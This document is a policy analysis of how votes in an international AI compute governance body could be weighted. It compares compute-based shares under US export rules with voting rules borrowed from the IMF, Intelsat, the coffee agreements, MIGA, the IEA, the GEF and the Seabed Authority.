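The factor of 2.5 comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, which estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about six times in 2023. If sales kept growing at that rate, the total stock would eventually grow at the same rate, because recent chips would make up most of it. Epoch AI's estimates of growth in total capacity are higher. An earlier one is about 3.3 times a year since 2022, and *AI chips* gives 2.6 times for the most recent year.

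Growth may slow further. Epoch AI sees some evidence of this in the sales data, though it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Money also limits growth, since capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* argues that a faster build-out would require dramatic economic changes. But even if the stock grew by only 50 percent a year, the bloc's share would still fall from 75 to 57.4 percent in three years if it received half of the new chips.

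Nothing at the IMF has changed that fast. The American voting share fell by about 15 points between 1944, when the IMF was designed, and 1999. The bloc in the even-split example loses as much in the first year. The world economy has grown by 56 percent in nominal terms since 2012, according to the R24N article on the IMF's resources. A compute stock that multiplies by 2.5 each year would grow that much in about six months.

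A review every five years, as at the IMF, would be much too slow. The stock would grow almost 98-fold in that time, so the chips counted at the first review would make up only about 1 percent of the total by the second.

However, fast growth changes national shares only if the new chips go to different places from the old ones, and lately they have gone mostly to the United States. The country received 72 percent of the compute supplied since 2022 and 78 percent of new chips in the first half of 2026. If it started with 72 percent of the votes and continued to receive 78 percent of new chips, annual updates would raise its voting share to 77.6 percent after three years. Frozen votes would then protect the other members, and the United States would be the member seeking a revision.

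Ownership has become more concentrated too. Epoch AI found that the share of world compute owned by the five largest American cloud and internet companies rose from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025. Chinese companies then owned just over 5 percent, according to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Their share has been falling, though the 5 percent figure excludes smuggled chips.

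It is hard to predict whether this will continue, especially for China. Federal Reserve staff charted the clusters that companies plan to build by 2030 but left China out because they had too little information about its projects.

How fast votes shifted would also depend on the unit used to measure compute. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in the same year that its raw compute grew 2.6 times. Running agents depends on memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed, and newer hardware has improved in all three. Counting that capacity instead of raw compute would shift votes faster towards whoever had bought the latest chips.

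### What export rules have done to national shares

In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to limit compute for most of the world through its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies could buy advanced chips almost freely, most other countries faced caps, and countries such as China were shut out. The limits in the table come from the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The last column compares them with a world stock of about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a figure derived from Epoch AI's estimate that Google's 5 million were roughly a quarter of the total.

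| Buyer | Limit in advanced chips | Approximate share of world compute (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 18 allies and partners | None | No limit |
| Other eligible countries, per country | 50,000 | 0.25 |
| The same, if the government signed an arrangement with the United States | 100,000 | 0.5 |
| A company approved as a "National Verified End User" | 320,000 over two years | 1.6 |

Orders of up to about 1,700 chips did not count towards the national caps. American cloud companies could get general permission to build abroad on condition that they kept at least half of their computing power in the United States and placed no more than a quarter outside the top tier, with a maximum of 7 percent in any one second-tier country (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). If the five largest had all operated under these conditions with 71 percent of the world's compute, they would have had to keep at least 35 percent of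 the world total in the United States.

Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) infers that one aim of the AI diffusion rule was to concentrate the compute for training the largest models in the United States and trusted partners. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* emphasises smuggling, arguing that fewer spare chips around the world would mean fewer that could be smuggled into China. The rule could have served both purposes.

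If votes had followed installed compute, these caps would also have limited votes. A government could double its national cap by aligning its export controls, clean energy policy and technology security with those of the United States. The extra votes would have gone to governments that had already accepted American policy, strengthening the American position beyond its own share of the votes.

The caps never took effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters would have had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it was withdrawing the rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). It planned a replacement but gave no timeline or content, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs*. In the same week, President Trump visited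 Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates and backed large sales of American chips to both. Neither had been among the 18 allies, so within days a decision made in Washington had greatly improved their prospects of obtaining compute.

Licences are only one influence on where data centres go. Epoch AI warned in April 2026 that a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

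The rules have changed where China gets its compute as well as how much it gets. After the United States tightened controls on Nvidia's H20 chip, official Nvidia exports paused, and Huawei became China's main source of AI computing power. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced it would allow sales of the H200, which McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, calls the most powerful AI chip the United States had ever approved for China.

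Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will produce about 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, according to Epoch AI. By the middle of that year, the US government had approved exports of about as many AI chips to China. If all of these shipped and each matched an H100 in speed, as the H200 does on paper, six months of American licences would give China as much new compute as a year of Huawei's production. If votes were weighted by compute, the US licensing agency could then affect China's voting share about as much as Huawei could.

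Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* notes that applicants for H200 licences must show that the exports will not reduce the chip capacity available to American customers. This condition protects the quantity of chips Americans can buy, but their share of world compute could still fall if production grew and the additional chips went abroad. When chips are scarce, the condition puts American customers ahead of importing states, which have no such protection. The Institute for Progress (IFP) argued that if factories could not meet global demand, selling China the B30A, a stronger Nvidia chip proposed for that market, would leave fewer chips for the rest of the world as well as for the United States.

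China could avoid American licences by making its own chips, but probably not soon. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, about 25 times Huawei's output. Export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, and Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling in ten times as much of this memory as China produced would raise that to only about 11 percent. These forecasts are uncertain because the industry is secretive, and China's memory makers could expand faster than Epoch AI expects.

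Governments also control the flow of chips imperfectly. According to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), TSMC made about 3 million chip dies for Huawei, which had ordered them through a proxy company. RAND estimates that these were equivalent to about 1 million H100s, roughly half of what China probably had in total at the end of 2025. RAND thought all smuggling added far less, only tens of thousands of chips, but Epoch AI's later median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents suggests that smuggling added a similar amount.

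Epoch AI explains that current US rules generally allow Chinese companies to rent compute outside China, subject to restrictions on its use and checks against sanctions lists. The controls on shipments to China therefore give those companies a reason to rent in countries such as Malaysia, which would gain votes if votes depended on where compute is located.

It is hard to say how much of the change in national shares the export rules have caused. China's share would have fallen somewhat without them, because American companies have bought so many chips. But the licensing decisions of 2025 and 2026 involved enough chips to matter, and the United States did not need the affected countries' agreement to make them.

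### Would legislatures have to approve each revision?

Congress has to approve a change in the American IMF quota because a 1945 law requires it, and a larger quota commits public money. Changing compute weights would not commit public money, since private companies own most of the chips. The founders of a compute regime could write a formula into the treaty and have the regime's staff apply it to new data every quarter. Legislatures would approve the treaty once, and the weights would then change without further votes.

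Founding members might still refuse an automatic formula, because they would be agreeing to future losses without knowing how large they might be. IMF members have never let a formula set their quotas, even though GDP changes slowly and they could estimate their losses quite well. Congress could also pass a law like the one it passed in 1945 as a condition of joining. It might have more reason to do so now, since the regime could restrict what American companies sell.

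If revisions did need legislation, a government's support would not guarantee them. The Trump administration supports the 2023 IMF quota increase, and in spring 2026 the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, was optimistic that Congress would approve it (Fitzgerald, *US Treasury's Bessent repeats calls for IMF and World Bank to drop climate plans*). The increase was still awaiting approval that autumn. By then, a compute stock growing 2.5-fold a year would have multiplied more than tenfold since the IMF's governors agreed to the increase.

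Export rules can change much faster. The Commerce Department issued the 2025 caps under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which rules should have "the flexibility to be adapted", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, two days before its publication, and the department withdrew it four months later. Congress did not have to approve either step, and foreign governments could submit comments but not vote.

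Suppose the United States joined a compute regime but kept this power over exports. With fixed weights, it could change the distribution of chips within months, while other members waited years for their votes to reflect the change. With automatic weights, their votes would adjust quickly, but an American agency would influence how many votes each of them had. The founders could prevent this by transferring the licensing power to the regime. That would probably need an act of Congress, and the members with the most votes would then control the licences.

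### The case for weighting votes by compute

Supporters of compute weights can apply the reasoning used at Bretton Woods and argue that states that pay for data centres, power stations and chips have more to lose from bad rules, and that their cooperation matters most to the regime. Votes based on compute would also reward investment more directly than IMF quotas do. An IMF member cannot increase its quota without other members' agreement, but under a compute rule with regular updates, a state could gain votes by building data centres. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, which is much shorter than the interval between IMF quota reviews.

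The model supports part of this argument, since new builders would need only a few years to gain a large share if they could get the chips. But the rapid growth that makes this possible also reduces the share they keep from anything they have already built. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2, has a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Adding one like it to the world's stock at the end of 2025 would have given its host about 7 percent of the total. If the stock grew 2.5-fold each year and the data centre opened two years later, it would provide just over 1 percent.

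The European Union's plans face the same problem. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Union intends to have five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. If each chip counts as four H100s, about the average for those Nvidia is shipping in 2026, 500,000 chips would make up about 1.6 percent of world compute at the end of 2027. The Union would also need considerable private investment just to keep its present share, which is below 5 percent.

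Rewarding investment could also undermine a regime meant to limit large training runs, because it would give more votes to the states that had built the most capacity for them. A government that expected restrictions on new data centres would have a reason to build as many as possible before the rules took effect.

A stronger argument is that the suppliers may not join on any other terms, which is why Forethought would give the United States a majority. In its plan, the United States would share its costs, gain access to foreign researchers and get priority access to the newest chips. The other members could perhaps promise to sell the most advanced chips only to the joint project. Forethought considers American membership plausible partly because the United States would give up little, since it would still control most of what happens.

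Forethought says importing states that joined would get the right to buy frontier chips, a share of the profits and some influence over decisions. States that stayed outside but kept to the rules would also get part of the profits, and could buy access to some of the project's models. If the United States developed AGI alone, other countries would be largely shut out of control and benefits, so even a small share of the votes in a body dominated by suppliers could be worth accepting.

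The history of the 2025 caps supports this argument. Importing states are already subject to rules that the United States writes and can withdraw at will. A voting regime could give them advance notice, shared data and a formal place to object, even if they usually lost the vote.

The bargain's value depends on whether the regime would also bind the suppliers. Under Forethought's plan, importing states would accept limits on training large models but gain little control over the United States, which could still make ordinary decisions alone. Forethought wants to avoid locking in major decisions and treats its treaty as an interim arrangement, to be replaced within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. But the draft leaves open what would happen if members failed to agree on a replacement. Until the treaty was replaced, the United States could use its 52 percent of the equity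 to block any amendment that reduced its share.

Importing states also have options besides a supplier-led regime or no regime at all. Abecassis and colleagues propose that countries outside the United States and China pool their computing infrastructure, researchers and data to develop frontier models together. They argue that a state acting alone becomes dependent if it adopts American or Chinese systems and weak if it limits their use. The pool would begin far behind. By their figures, the G7 countries other than the United States had 79,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025, against 1,079,000 in the United States and 231,000 in China. They cite DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that came close to the leading models while spending less, as evidence that a smaller budget need not be decisive.

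Such a partnership could give its members more control over AI models and perhaps a stronger position in negotiations with the United States, but it would do much less about the supply of chips. Abecassis and colleagues recommend concentrating on models instead of trying to remove every dependency at once, so the partners would still buy most of their chips from American designers. Joining a regime dominated by suppliers could therefore still be worthwhile for them if it guaranteed deliveries that the United States could not cancel on its own.

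## Voting rules that give importing states weight

In the International Coffee Organization, importing states as a group have as many votes as exporting states. The World Bank Group's Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency also gives equal vote totals to two groups of members, originally developed and developing countries. Rules like these could give importing states more influence over a compute regime than votes weighted by chips would. But each rule came out of a particular bargain, which the stronger members had their own reasons for accepting.

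### Votes that follow use: Intelsat

Intelsat, the organisation that ran the first global satellite network, weighted votes by how much each member used it. States took part through signatories, usually a telephone company or a government telecommunications office. Every 1 March, Intelsat recalculated the signatories' investment shares from what they owed for using the satellites over the previous six months. Each signatory had to finance the network in proportion to its share, so one that gained votes also had to contribute more money.

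Only some kinds of use counted towards votes. Article IX of the Intelsat agreement, reproduced in *Space Law* by Japan's space agency, JAXA, included international public traffic and domestic traffic to places across the sea or behind extreme natural barriers, so the United States could not gain votes by moving ordinary domestic television onto the satellites.

No governor on Intelsat's board could cast more than 40 percent of the votes, and the other governors shared any excess equally. A substantive decision needed the support of either four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all but three governors, regardless of their votes. A governor with 40 percent could prevent a two-thirds majority alone, because the others had only 60 percent. But he needed three allies, on a board of about 20, to prevent approval by all but three governors.

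The United States began in 1964 with 61 percent of the votes in Intelsat, the international satellite organization. Comsat, a private company that Congress had created, held the American share. Under the interim rules, important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5 points, which required some European support. After 60 days the extra requirement fell to 8.5 points, which the United States could get without Europe, according to Forethought. The permanent agreement took effect in 1973. As other countries sent more traffic by satellite, the American share shrank to roughly a fifth by the late 1990s. The United States did not have to consent to each reduction, and Congress did not have to approve a contribution because Comsat provided the money.

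According to Forethought, the United States could have built a satellite system alone but was this generous because it wanted the good publicity of an international one. It also needed partners, because other countries had to build the ground stations at their end of international calls. By contrast, a data centre can run without a foreign partner once the chips have arrived.

In 2001 Intelsat transferred its satellites to a private company. A smaller intergovernmental body, ITSO, kept some supervisory duties, and each state has one vote in its assembly. According to ITSO's *Report of the DG on the Amended Article XII(c)(ii)* (2026), more than two-thirds of the states represented approved an amendment in March 2007 to protect orbital positions they regard as a common heritage. Votes based on use had made sense while the members jointly owned the network, but the members of a compute regime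 would probably never own most of the chips.

### Equal votes for two sides: coffee and MIGA

The International Coffee Organization counts the votes of exporters and importers separately. Under the treaty text in the British Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *International Coffee Agreement 2022* (2024), each side has 1,000 votes. Every member gets five basic votes, and the rest depend on its average trade over the previous four calendar years, half by volume and half by value. The council redistributes the votes each October, when the coffee year starts, and no member may have two-thirds or more of the votes on its side.

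If the coffee council cannot reach consensus, a decision needs 70 percent of the votes cast by exporting members and 70 percent of those cast by importing members. Any member with more than 30 percent of its side's votes can therefore block a decision alone. If three or fewer members on one side caused the defeat, the council can vote again within 48 hours. An earlier coffee agreement, printed in Ireland's treaty series (Department of Foreign Affairs, 2007), required only a simple majority or two-thirds on each side.

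The coffee agreements no longer limit exports, but from 1963 to 1989, with interruptions, they set how much each growing country could export. Importing members enforced the limits by refusing coffee that lacked a certificate of origin. This system is the closest precedent for a body that decides who may buy chips. It broke down when the United States and several growers of milder coffee wanted limits that reflected consumers' changing preferences, and Brazil would not accept a smaller share of the market. Members suspended the limits in July 1989, and prices roughly halved within months. The members' votes had kept up with changes in trade, but their export limits had not, and they could not agree on new limits because this required a majority of both exporters and importers.

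While the United States belonged to the organisation, importing members accounted for about 80 percent of world coffee consumption, according to the US Trade Representative's web page *Commodity Agreements*. The United States has left twice, in 1993 and 2018.

The Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency (MIGA), the World Bank's guarantee arm, insures foreign investors against political risks such as expropriation and war. It divides its members into Category One, originally the developed countries, and Category Two, originally the developing ones. According to the World Bank's *Allocation of Votes by Organization*, each member has one vote per share plus "parity votes", which bring the two categories to the same total. If every member gets the same number of parity votes $p$, then

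$$n_1 p + s_1 = n_2 p + s_2, \qquad p = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{n_2 - n_1}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of members in the two categories and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are their shares. Category One has more shares and fewer members, so $p$ is positive.

Ordinary decisions at MIGA need a majority of the votes cast, which neither category can supply alone if every member votes. Major decisions need two-thirds of all votes, cast by members holding at least 55 percent of the shares, according to Justice Canada's *Bretton Woods and Related Agreements Act* (1985). The United States had 14.81 percent of MIGA's votes in June 2025, according to the World Bank's *United States* (2026), too few to block either kind of decision alone.

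The founders also required support from both categories before MIGA could begin. Its convention came into force in April 1988, after at least five Category One states and 15 Category Two states had ratified it and together subscribed a third of the capital, according to Qanoon.om, an Omani legal database.

### Counting members as well as money or oil

The International Energy Agency (IEA) began in 1974 as a group of oil importers, after Arab producers had cut off supplies to some of them. Its consumption-based votes give importing states all the power because OPEC, the exporters' cartel, has no part in the agency. The treaty text on Likumi.lv, Latvia's official legal site, gives each of the 30 members three general votes and divides another 100 among them according to oil consumption. The United States has 45 of the 190 votes, Japan 17 and Germany 10.

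A majority at the IEA requires 60 percent of all votes, or 114, and half of the general votes cast. The United States can't block a decision alone. Even with Japan and Germany, it would have 72 votes, leaving 118 for the other members, so the three would need a fourth member with at least five votes to block a decision. New obligations not already in the treaty require unanimity.

The IEA's members have to review the weights every year, but a change needs unanimity, so any member can veto it. In the IMF, only the United States has a veto over quotas. South Korea has one IEA consumption vote and Germany has seven, although South Korea now uses more oil.

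The treaty guards better against blocking when oil runs short, because its emergency measures, which include sharing oil, begin unless members vote to stop them. Withholding help from a single country that is short of oil takes 81 of the 90 general votes, or 27 of the 30 members, so any four members, however small, can keep the measures going. In practice, members have usually agreed by consensus to release stocks together, as they did in 1991 and 2022, instead of using the formal sharing scheme. Founders of a compute regime could likewise make a minimum delivery of chips to importing states automatic unless a large majority voted against it.

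The Global Environment Facility (GEF), which pays for environmental projects in developing countries, uses a double majority when its governing Council cannot reach consensus. Of the Council's 32 seats, 16 go to developing countries, 14 to developed countries and two to Central and Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. If consensus fails, any Council member can demand a formal vote, and a proposal then needs 60 percent of the participating states and 60 percent of all contributions, according to GEF's *Amendments to Instrument for the Establishment of a Restructured Global Environment Facility* (2023). More than 40 percent of the states can therefore block a decision, as can donors with more than 40 percent of contributions. No single donor has given that much, and in practice the Council has worked by consensus.

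Contributions to the GEF count permanently towards a member's votes. Members had replenished the fund eight times by 2022, according to the GEF's *Instrument for the Establishment of the Restructured Global Environment Facility* (2025). If every round were the same size, a state that first contributed in the ninth round and paid a fifth of that round's total would have only about 2 percent of the contribution votes. A donor that paid heavily in the 1990s and then stopped would keep most of its weight for years.

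### Chambers, and the American refusal to join

The International Seabed Authority regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. Each member has one vote, but its 36-seat Council contains four chambers with different interests. Under an agreement of 1994, four members represent large consumers or importers of the minerals, four represent the biggest investors in seabed mining, and four represent major exporters. Developing countries in the remaining seats form the fourth chamber. A decision of substance needs two-thirds of the Council and fails if a majority in any chamber opposes it. Three of the four large consumers can therefore block it, but no state can do so alone. (Forethought describes the test as a majority in favour in each chamber, which would be stricter, because abstentions could then defeat a proposal.)

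The United States has never joined the Authority. In 1982 it rejected the Convention on the Law of the Sea, which created the Authority, largely because of the convention's mining rules. The 1994 agreement rewrote those rules and reserved a Council seat for the United States among the consumers. President Clinton signed it, but the Senate, which must approve treaties by a two-thirds majority, has never voted on it.

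Forethought suggests that the United States stayed out of the Authority because the developing countries in it would not accept weighted voting. This can only be part of the reason, because the American government was willing to join in 1994 without weighted votes, and the remaining obstacle was the Senate. Staying out has also let the United States act alone. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up American permits for mining in international waters. A supplier state outside a compute regime could likewise keep licensing chips under its own law.

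### One compute body under four rules

Suppose a compute regime has two supplier states, A and B, and three importing states, C, D and E. A dominates chip design and has most of the data centres, and B is a smaller country that fabricates chips. Each member contributes to the budget in proportion to its compute.

| Member | Role | Share of compute and of contributions (%) | Share of its side's chip trade (%) |
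|---|---|---|---|
| A | Supplier | 60 | 60 |
| B | Supplier | 10 | 40 |
| C | Importer | 15 | 50 |
| D | Importer | 10 | 33 |
| E | Importer | 5 | 17 |

The members must vote on a rule for allocating new chips. Intelsat's thresholds suit a board of about 20, so they are reduced here to three members with two-thirds of the votes, or any four members. The coffee rule still requires 70 percent on each side, the GEF rule still requires 60 percent on each of its two tests, and the MIGA rule still requires a simple majority. The MIGA calculation uses contributions in place of shares, so $p = (70-30)/(3-2) = 40$.

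| Rule | Votes of A, B, C, D, E | Who can pass the rule | Who can block it alone | Fewest importers that can block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute only, simple majority | 60, 10, 15, 10, 5 | A | A | None can |
| Intelsat | 40, 15, 20, 15, 10 | Any four; or A with B and C, B and D, C and D, or C and E | Nobody | C and D |
| Coffee | 599, 401 for suppliers; 498, 333, 169 for importers | A, B, C and D together | A, B, C or D | C or D |
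| GEF | One each, and 60, 10, 15, 10, 5 | A with any two others | A | All three |
| MIGA | 100, 50, 55, 50, 45 | A and C; A with any two others; or B, C and D | Nobody | All three |

All four borrowed rules end A's power to decide alone, and none lets the importing states overrule both suppliers. If the importers proposed to reserve a fifth of new chips for themselves and both suppliers objected, the proposal would fail under each rule. If B supported the proposal, B and the three importers could outvote A under the Intelsat and MIGA rules, but not under the other two.

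The coffee rule protects importing states best against a deal made at their expense. Under the GEF rule, the suppliers need only one importer's vote to pass an allocation that harms the other two, and they could offer that importer extra chips in return. Under the coffee rule, they would have to win over both C and D. However, the coffee rule also lets each of four members block any change, including one that would help importers. E's votes give it no influence, because C and D decide whether a proposal passes on the importing side.

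With only two suppliers, the coffee rule always gives both a veto. Each member must have less than two-thirds of its side's votes and a decision needs 70 percent on each side, so neither supplier can carry its side alone. If a decision needed only a simple majority on each side, A could carry the supplier side alone, any two importers could carry the importer side, and B, C and D would lose their individual vetoes.

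Basic votes and caps do less than they appear to if the founders adopt them without changing the threshold. If the body divides a fraction $\beta$ of all votes equally among its five members and the rest by compute, A's share in percent is

$$60(1-\beta) + 20\beta = 60 - 40\beta$$

If basic votes made up 5.5 percent of the total, as at the IMF, A would still hold 57.8 percent. A would lose its majority only if basic votes made up more than a quarter of the total. The IEA's proportion, 90 of 190, would cut A's share to 41 percent, but A would narrowly keep a veto because the other four would have 112 votes and need 114. A 40 percent cap would also let A block any decision that needed more than 60 percent. Intelsat avoided this kind of veto because its second route to a decision counted governors regardless of their voting shares.

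### Inflated purchases and borrowed compute

If purchases earned votes, importing states would have a reason to overstate them. Suppose E reports twice its true imports under the coffee rule. Its votes rise from 169 to about 286, and C and E together now have enough votes to pass a measure on the importing side without D, which loses its veto. E's gain comes entirely from other importers, because their side still has 1,000 votes, so importers would have a reason to check one another's figures. If all states instead shared a single pool of votes based on world purchases, every inflated figure would also take votes from the suppliers.

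Traders can also inflate the figures without lying. The coffee agreement counts shipments from any origin, so beans that a country imports and re-exports count toward its import total. The European Union votes as a single member, and trade among its own states counts toward its total too. Under the same rule, a chip assembled into a server in one country and installed in another could raise the import votes of both.

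The coffee organisation has some protection against false claims. Members' dues and votes are based on the same trade data, so a member that overstates its trade to gain votes also owes more. Certificates of origin provide a second record, and a member that is six months late with its dues loses its vote until it pays. Dues would be a weak deterrent for chips, because the organisation's running costs would be tiny compared with the value of the supply at stake. Suppliers' sales records would help more, but they would omit smuggled chips, and using them would mean that suppliers provide the numbers that set importers' votes.

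Use is harder to fake than purchases if members have to pay for it, but a state could still rent compute that it doesn't need. Intelsat divided a signatory's charges by the number of days on which it owed them, and ignored anyone with fewer than 90 such days in the six months. Heavy use for 90 days therefore counted as much as the same use for the whole period. That mattered little for satellites, but customers can rent chips by the hour. One percent of the world's compute at the end of 2025 was about 200,000 H100-equivalents. At an assumed $2 an hour for each, renting that many for 90 days would cost

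$$200{,}000 \times 24 \times 90 \times \$2 \approx \$860 \text{ million}$$

The votes would last for a year. A rich state might consider them cheap, but most poor states could not afford them, much as Druschke and Nievas found with IMF votes. A longer measuring period and a lower cap would make the tactic more expensive but would not stop it.

Members could exploit MIGA's rule in a different way, because they choose their category when they join. If B registered as an importer, A would be the only supplier and parity would give it half of all votes. A could then block any decision, and could pass one with the support of any other member. B might do this in return for a favour from A. The founders would need an objective test of who counts as a supplier, such as the net exporter rule in the coffee agreement. They would also have to decide how the test applied to a country like the United States,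 which designs most AI chips but imports finished machines.

Contributions are harder to inflate under the GEF rule because the money has to arrive, but the count of participants can be manipulated. A supplier could encourage small friendly states to join, perhaps by promising them chips, and each would count as much as a large importer. The coffee rule limits this effect because a newcomer with little trade gets few votes beyond its five basic ones.

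Suppliers could also influence votes by deciding where chips go, as in the earlier model of a bloc that controls new supply. Under Intelsat's formula, a supplier that withheld chips from C would reduce C's use and therefore C's votes. Under the coffee rule, the supplier could shift votes from C to D but could not reduce the importers' total.

### Why suppliers might stay out

A would give up sole control under any of the four borrowed rules, and would gain nothing unless it needed the other members. It would probably find the Intelsat and MIGA rules hardest to accept, because the others could outvote it. A would have a veto under the GEF rule, and also under the coffee rule as long as it had more than 30 percent of the suppliers' trade. The Forethought plan would give the United States 52 percent of the votes, less than the 61 percent it began with at Intelsat but well above the 40 percent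 cap in Intelsat's permanent agreement.

The United States has accepted weaker positions elsewhere when it had little to lose. MIGA can't direct American companies, and GEF donors decide how much to give at each replenishment. At the IEA, the United States can block new obligations, which require unanimity, and it can leave on twelve months' notice. A body with binding power over chip exports would require it to give up much more. If that body gave suppliers the same safeguards, they could refuse any new allocation rule or leave before the rule hurt them.

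The IEA's members avoided part of this difficulty by writing their sharing scheme into the treaty in 1974, when none of them knew which would be short of oil next. Chip suppliers already know they would be giving, not receiving. They might still agree to a guaranteed minimum in return for benefits such as common rules on smuggling, access to markets, or sites with cheap electricity.

Whether A can safely stay out may depend on B. In the example, B fabricates chips and A designs them. If B joined and the members agreed to favour one another in supply, A would risk losing its manufacturer. The 1962 coffee agreement included a similar threat: importing members would in some circumstances limit purchases from countries outside it. Coffee buyers could turn to other growers, but importing states that refused A's chips would have few substitutes, so a threat from B would be much more credible than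 one from C, D and E.

If A stayed out anyway, the body would cover only 40 percent of the compute in the example. B would hold all of the supplier votes under the coffee rule, which bars any member from holding two-thirds of its side's votes. The MIGA formula would give a negative number of parity votes, because the importers would have both more members and more shares. The founders could repair either rule, but B would still represent all suppliers and could block any decision. B might therefore prefer a body without A, even though importing states would gain much less from it.

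### What each rule would fix

The table shows how far each organisation's rules avoid the IMF's problems of outdated shares, a single member's veto and legislative delay.

| Organisation | Outdated weights | Veto by one member | Delay by a legislature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat | Removed by yearly recalculation | Removed by the second route to a decision | Removed for changes in votes |
| Coffee | Largely removed, though the data cover four years | Remains for a member with over 30% of its side | Removed for changes in votes |
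| IEA | Remains | Removed for ordinary decisions; every member has one over weights | Reduced, since the governing board changes the weights |
| GEF | Remains in part, because old contributions never expire | Arises only if one donor exceeds 40% | Removed for amendments, but legislatures still approve contributions |
| MIGA | Removed between the two groups, remains within them | Removed at present shareholdings | Remains where a legislature must approve new shares |
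| Seabed Authority | Mostly avoided, since members have equal votes | Removed | Remains for joining |

Automatic recalculation is the easiest remedy to apply to compute. Even the coffee agreement's four-year average would not lag far behind a fast-growing trade. If chip imports grew 2.5-fold each year, the latest year would make up 62 percent of the four-year total. But recalculation helps importing states only if they are getting more of the new chips or if the rule fixes importers' total votes, as the coffee and MIGA rules do.

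Removing a veto often weakens the protection for importers. The coffee rule keeps several vetoes and protects importers most, while the Intelsat rule has none and lets A pass a decision with the right two partners. A compromise could require both sides to approve a new allocation formula but let the staff apply it each year without a vote. Members could still disagree over the formula, as Brazil and the United States did over coffee, so the rule would need a default for years when they failed to agree. A default like the IEA's, in which help flows until a large majority stops it, would favour importing states, while keeping the last allocation in place would favour whoever had done well from it.

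Legislative delay depends partly on how a treaty is drafted. Amendments to Intelsat's operating agreement could pass with the approval of 85 percent of the signatories, whatever their investment shares, and 90 days after formal notice they bound everyone who stayed. The GEF's Assembly approved changes to its founding text in August 2023, partly so that it could serve a new treaty on life in the high seas. The changes needed approval from the three agencies that run the GEF's projects, but no national ratification. One of those agencies approved them in March 2024 through the United Nations Environment Assembly's *Amendments to the Instrument for the Establishment of the Restructured Global Environment* (2024).

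None of these voting rules can make a legislature approve the founding treaty. The IEA's founders shortened the wait by applying their treaty provisionally from November 1974, as the United Nations treaty series records. It came into force 14 months later, once six states with 60 percent of the votes had completed their approval procedures. Until then, each state applied it only as far as its existing laws allowed. A US administration could join a compute regime early in the same way, since it already has wide powers over chip exports. But if Congress had not approved the treaty, a later administration could withdraw just as quickly.
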